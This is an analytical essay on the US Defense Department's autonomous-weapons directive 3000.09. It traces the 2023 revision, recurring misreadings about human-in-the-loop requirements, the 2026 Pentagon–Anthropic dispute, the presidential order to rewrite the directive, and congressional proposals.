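| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | Must not select new targets if communications fail | No separate condition, but the weapon must have no autonomous mode |
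| Emergency waiver | The three officials request it; cannot cover the legal review | Any one of the reviewing officials may request it; no exception for the legal review |

Of the three added checks, one covers risks to people and objects that are not targets and applies before development. The other two cover the AI principles, one at each stage. The removal of the legal exception from the waiver clause may matter less than it seems, because another paragraph of the directive requires legal reviews.

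The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles loosens the policy the most. Scharre points out that it isn't limited to time-critical or saturation attacks, as the exemption for defending crewed platforms and bases is. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". A drone deep in enemy territory could treat almost any nearby weapon as a threat. He imagined a robot dog, carrying supplies and an autonomous cannon, that wanders near enemy tanks and opens fire without anyone having sought senior approval. The exemption doesn't cover targeting people, but the tanks would have people inside. An operator would still have to supervise the cannon and be able to stop it.

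### How people received it

Scharre thought the review process was largely unchanged in essence but much better explained. He also noticed that some of the wording was weaker. The 2012 directive required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the new one requires it to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. Another requirement is stricter, because a weapon must now complete its engagements within a geographic area as well as a time frame that fits its commander's intentions. Scharre took this to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and space.

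Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the longer text might look daunting but was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", because they would now know the process they had to go through and the criteria they had to satisfy. Mary Wareham, a founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". Their reading is compatible with Allen's. He wanted developers to stop ruling out weapons that policy allowed, and the critics objected to the likely result. In early 2023, it was still unclear whether clearer rules would produce more applications.

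Allen commented approvingly on the update in Defense One's *When May a Robot Kill?* (2023). He said it showed that the department believed it could use autonomous weapons responsibly, including AI-enabled ones that apply lethal force, and that it wanted "a high bar both procedurally and technically for such systems, but not a ban". He did not say there whether the update met his four requests.

Human Rights Watch called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. It no longer described the policy as a moratorium, and correctly stated that the text does not absolutely prohibit any autonomous weapon. It complained that nobody had explained what an "appropriate" level of human judgment was, and neither the 2012 text nor the 2023 text does. It also objected that the department had deleted several references to "control". An unnamed Pentagon official replied at a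 briefing on January 30 that the department had deleted them for "technical accuracy", because the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment.

Human Rights Watch also made a weaker objection, to the new definition of an "unintended engagement". The 2012 text defined it as force "resulting in damage to" unintended targets, and the new one defines it as force "against" them. The group feared that this would leave out indirect harm to civilians, but the official answered that the aim was to broaden the definition. Neither account mentions that the new definition, like the old one, also includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage, which covers much of what the group was worried about.

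### Whether Allen influenced the text

The update was coming anyway because of the ten-year rule. Before Allen published, Horowitz had raised the growth of AI and the defunct reviewing office in an interview with Breaking Defense, and the new text deals with both. Outside the Pentagon, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations also urged a refresh ahead of the tenth anniversary. Horowitz attributed the timing of the release to "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy", and he cited the ten-year rule again in a 2025 article for War on the Rocks.

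The directive's flow chart and its test for modified weapons most resemble Allen's requests. Drafters working from his list might well have written them, but so might anyone trying to fix a review process that program offices did not know how to start. Scharre infers from the number of procedural changes that people inside the department had been asking for such guidance. The directive does not define "AI-enabled", which is weak evidence against Allen's influence, because that definition was the first item on his list and one of the two that he thought required changing the policy itself.

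No public document or statement shows that the drafters used the commentary. The closest evidence comes from January 2024, when Allen interviewed Horowitz on stage and asked what he had been trying to achieve with the update. According to the transcript, CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Horowitz replied that Allen had written about the issue "persuasively", then described the same confusion inside the department that Allen had. But he was complimenting his host, and he did not credit Allen with any part of the text.

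Allen's effect on press coverage is easier to document. Defense One quoted his commentary in its report on the new directive to explain what people had misunderstood. It also repeated his weak case against General Murray.

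## The same misreadings after 2023 and the rewrite ordered in 2026

When the Pentagon released the 2023 directive, Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other reporters that one aim was "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon" of its contents. More than three years later, a Defense Department official was still telling journalists that the directive keeps a human operator in the loop. By then, President Donald Trump had ordered another update, due in early September 2026. No new version had appeared publicly by December 5, 2026, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force. Allen's two main corrections hold for that text, which neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack.

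### Horowitz at CSIS in January 2024

According to the CSIS transcript of his interview with Allen, Horowitz described the 2023 update as "mostly a good governance move". He said people outside the department suspected it of "building killer robots in the basement", while some inside thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, either in general or with particular characteristics. He had wanted the revision to make clear what policy allowed, but he did not say whether it had worked.

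Allen thought the senior review's name understated an "astonishingly senior review process", and Horowitz agreed that getting the approvals was "a huge bureaucratic lift".

In August 2023 an unnamed Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop (2023) that "we have started that [3000.09] process", adding that the details were classified. The remark could mean only that officials had begun setting up the new procedure, or it could mean that a weapon was under review. If so, Allen's statement that no organization had even tried to put a weapon through the process was out of date within fourteen months.

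Demand for autonomy was also growing, so clearer rules would not be the only possible reason for a first application. Horowitz told Allen about Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and about the jamming of drones in Ukraine. Allen said that when jamming cuts the link to a remotely piloted system, the system is useless unless it can operate autonomously.

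### Three myths

Horowitz had left the Pentagon by May 2025, when he returned to the subject in War on the Rocks. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed three myths that the update had not fully dispelled:

- The directive prohibits some or all autonomous weapons.
- It requires a human in the loop whenever a weapon uses force at the tactical level.
- It limits research, experiments and prototypes.

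Allen had already corrected the first two misreadings in 2022. Horowitz added, from inside knowledge, that the directive deliberately omits the phrase "human in the loop."

Allen did not discuss the third myth, and his wording could have encouraged it. He wrote that the directive applied to any organization "proposing to develop" an autonomous weapon, which a laboratory manager might take to include an experiment. Horowitz's reminder that the directive does not restrict early work may be the most useful point in the article for the research organizations Allen most wanted to reach. However, a prototype that troops use in operations counts as fielded and may need approval.

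Horowitz argued that the myths were holding the department back by making officials fear bureaucratic constraints that did not exist. He is a strong authority on what the directive means, but he named no program that had slowed down or stopped for this reason. His evidence that the second myth was common is also thin. He wrote that senior leaders sometimes mention a human-in-the-loop requirement, but his one example was an Air Force official who had said "meaningful human control", a phrase that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots uses and the US government opposes. Horowitz conceded that the official had been discussing the use of force in general rather than control of an individual weapon.

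He also made the review sound easier than he had in 2024, when he called it a "huge bureaucratic lift." He now described it as a "simple checklist" of things every weapon should be able to do. Both descriptions can be true if the criteria are familiar and the signatures are hard to get, but that reading does not support Allen's suggestion that the review set a much higher technical bar.

### Human judgment without a loop

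Horowitz's first example was the Phalanx, a gun that sailors normally control directly and switch to automatic only when more threats arrive than a person can track. He found human judgment both in the commander's decision to authorize the gun's use and in the operator's decision to change the mode. The Navy has had the gun since 1980 and recently used it in the Red Sea against missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement.

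Horowitz's next example was a future air-to-air missile for use where communications have failed. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then switches on its seeker, uses computer vision to look for a target and attacks it. Nobody can override the missile after launch. Horowitz compared this to firing today's AIM-120 missile and wrote that the difference is a smarter seeker.

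That comparison does not address whether the pilot or the missile selects the target, which determines the missile's category under the directive. Horowitz's description fits both possibilities. If the pilot fires at a particular flight of enemy aircraft and the missile only has to find it again, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the missile may attack any enemy aircraft it recognizes, it is autonomous, and it would need senior review because the exemptions for supervised weapons do not cover a missile that nobody can stop.

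Horowitz called the next case harder. The Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside a human pilot, who still oversees any use of force. Horowitz imagined a second generation that a commander could send to hunt enemy bombers, and each aircraft would identify the bombers and fire by itself. In his view, the commander's decision to send them would supply the human judgment. Gubrud had criticized the standard in 2013 because he suspected it might require no more than this.

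Horowitz thought such weapons suited only some missions, and his rule of thumb was that autonomy works best on a "cleaner" battlefield. Ships and aircraft are easier to recognize than individual people, and a weapon targeting people would also have to judge whether they were combatants. An autonomous tank would probably need close oversight because it could meet so many different situations.

He therefore proposed dropping the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". They suggest continuous human oversight, which even many conventional weapons do not have once fired. They also confuse the decision to attack with the choice of each target. He wanted officials to speak instead of human judgment and of the person responsible for the use of force.

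This would be more accurate, but the public would learn less from it. A person is responsible for the use of force whether a soldier picks every target or an aircraft picks its own, so an assurance of human responsibility does not distinguish between the two cases. Phrases such as "human in the loop" roughly do. Allen had kept those phrases and denied only that the directive required a human in the loop.

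### The nuclear exception

Allen wrote in June 2022 that the phrase "human in the loop" "never appears in DOD policy". Four months later, the department used it in its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy. In a passage that Horowitz quotes, the department promises to "maintain a human 'in the loop'" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

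Allen's sentence is therefore still true of the directive, which was his subject, but no longer true of Pentagon policy as a whole. The nuclear promise would not have made Colonel Pelini's claim correct, because he was talking about shooting down drones.

The exception supports Allen's reading of the directive. In October 2022 the department showed that it could write a human-in-the-loop rule when it wanted one, and three months later it reissued the weapons directive without the phrase. The nuclear promise also covers more than weapons, because software that helps inform a president's decision need not be part of a weapon. Horowitz found the wording awkward even in the nuclear case, but thought it arguably made sense given how destructive nuclear weapons are.

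### The quarrel with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over several issues, including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Noah Tan's Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the dispute as an example of how the directive's definitions entered mainstream debate. The misreadings now had practical consequences for companies, because a supplier that believed the directive required human approval of each attack might think it needed no such condition in its own contract.

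Much of the public argument concerned a different use of AI, software that suggests targets to people. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in June 2026, cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks on the first day of the American operation against Iran. The directive's categories do not fit such software well, because it is not itself a weapon that selects and engages targets.

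The same article contains the clearest example since 2023 of the old misreading. An unnamed Defense Department official cited Directive 3000.09 to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, but the directive does not say this.

The official may have meant only that a person always decides to activate the weapon, which would be close to Horowitz's view. But most readers would take the sentence to mean that a person approves each target. The statement is stronger evidence of confusion than General Murray's 2021 remark because the official cited the directive by number in a prepared response to a reporter. It is still only one statement, so it cannot show how many people in the department believe it.

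### The order to update the directive

Trump ordered a new version of the directive on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, and required yearly reviews after that. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and be consistent with the memorandum's general policy on AI.

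That policy could support quite different directives. Its instruction that agencies eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" could justify cutting back the senior review, but its requirement that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable could justify keeping it. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the memorandum as a whole puts speed of adoption ahead of cautious governance.

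The memorandum does not mention "human judgment" or a human in the loop. It defines AI by reference to a federal statute. Using that definition in the directive would fill part of the gap Allen identified, but the drafters would still have to decide how much AI makes a whole system "AI-enabled".

Other provisions seem to respond to the quarrel with Anthropic, although the memorandum names no company. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the policy.

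A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) feared that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then withdraw American access to their bases and airspace. He also feared that an adversary might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident. He asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. He wanted answers by June 26 and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS before that date.

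In early September, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* noted that the 90 days were about to run out. The Pentagon has not published an update since then, but it could have finished one by the deadline without releasing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some of the resulting policy may never become public.

### What Congress may add

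Congress could settle some of these questions by law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense policy bill on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer remove it by revising its own directive. It would also create a database of failures and near misses, and prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

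The draft keeps the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and makes it somewhat more specific. Weapons would have to allow operators to supervise them, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. NOTUS complained that the draft did not explain what human judgment would look like. The draft does list features a weapon must have, but it doesn't specify how much a person must decide.

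These features could change the policy more than codifying the review would. The 2023 directive lets senior officials approve an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises. Under the Senate draft, Horowitz's missile might be unlawful because no one can stop it after launch. The draft does not appear to require a person to approve each target, but it would come closer to requiring that someone be able to supervise the weapon and intervene, a role known as being "on the loop".

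A separate piece of defense legislation, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would require the defense secretary to give notice of waivers, which are one possible explanation for the lack of applicants before 2023. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

The policy bill, H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026), had made limited progress by the autumn. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared that version with the Senate committee's draft. A month later, Brest wrote in *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities* (2026) that Republicans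 had only a couple of weeks to pass their agenda before losing power to a Democratic majority. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December, and the Senate committee's provisions would still have to survive negotiations with the House.

### Whether the definitions need work

Tan's position in July 2026 was close to Allen's in 2022. He thought the directive needed clearer definitions but no overhaul. His best example concerns the 2023 definition of a "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks. In it, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if they searched the area for individual tanks, and Tan thought the directive should address such cases.

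He also pointed to weapons that could act autonomously but that militaries operate as semi-autonomous. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, yet its operator must approve the final attack. The 2023 directive already covers part of this problem by denying the semi-autonomous exemption to weapons designed with an autonomous mode, even if their crews have orders never to use it.

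Tan's own summary of the policy shows how easily people repeat the first myth. He wrote that on a "natural reading" of the directive, the military does not currently authorize deploying any offensive fully autonomous weapons. The directive does not prohibit such weapons, and its text cannot show whether senior officials have approved any. Tan did acknowledge that the department had not directly denied deploying them.

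*Defining Autonomy*, published by Allen's former institution, CSIS, after the June memorandum, proposes a broader change. It argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Allen had accepted the existing definition and wanted the Pentagon to explain it better. The CSIS proposal would cover more of the AI that caused the public argument in 2026. It would also make his F-35 question harder to answer, because officials would have to decide where a weapon ends when one program supplies targets to many aircraft and missiles.

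### Citation and agreement

Defense One's report on the 2023 directive is still the clearest use of Allen's commentary by name. Horowitz's 2025 article makes Allen's two main corrections but does not mention him. Like Allen, Tan uses Harpy to show that autonomous weapons are decades old, but he doesn't name Allen either, and Harpy is a common example.

These later writers agree with Allen, but that does not show they relied on him, since a careful reader could get the same corrections from the Congressional Research Service or the directive itself. There is little evidence that scholars or official reports drew on the commentary. After January 2023 they also had less reason to cite it, because it described a superseded text and the official who had overseen its replacement was explaining the new text himself.
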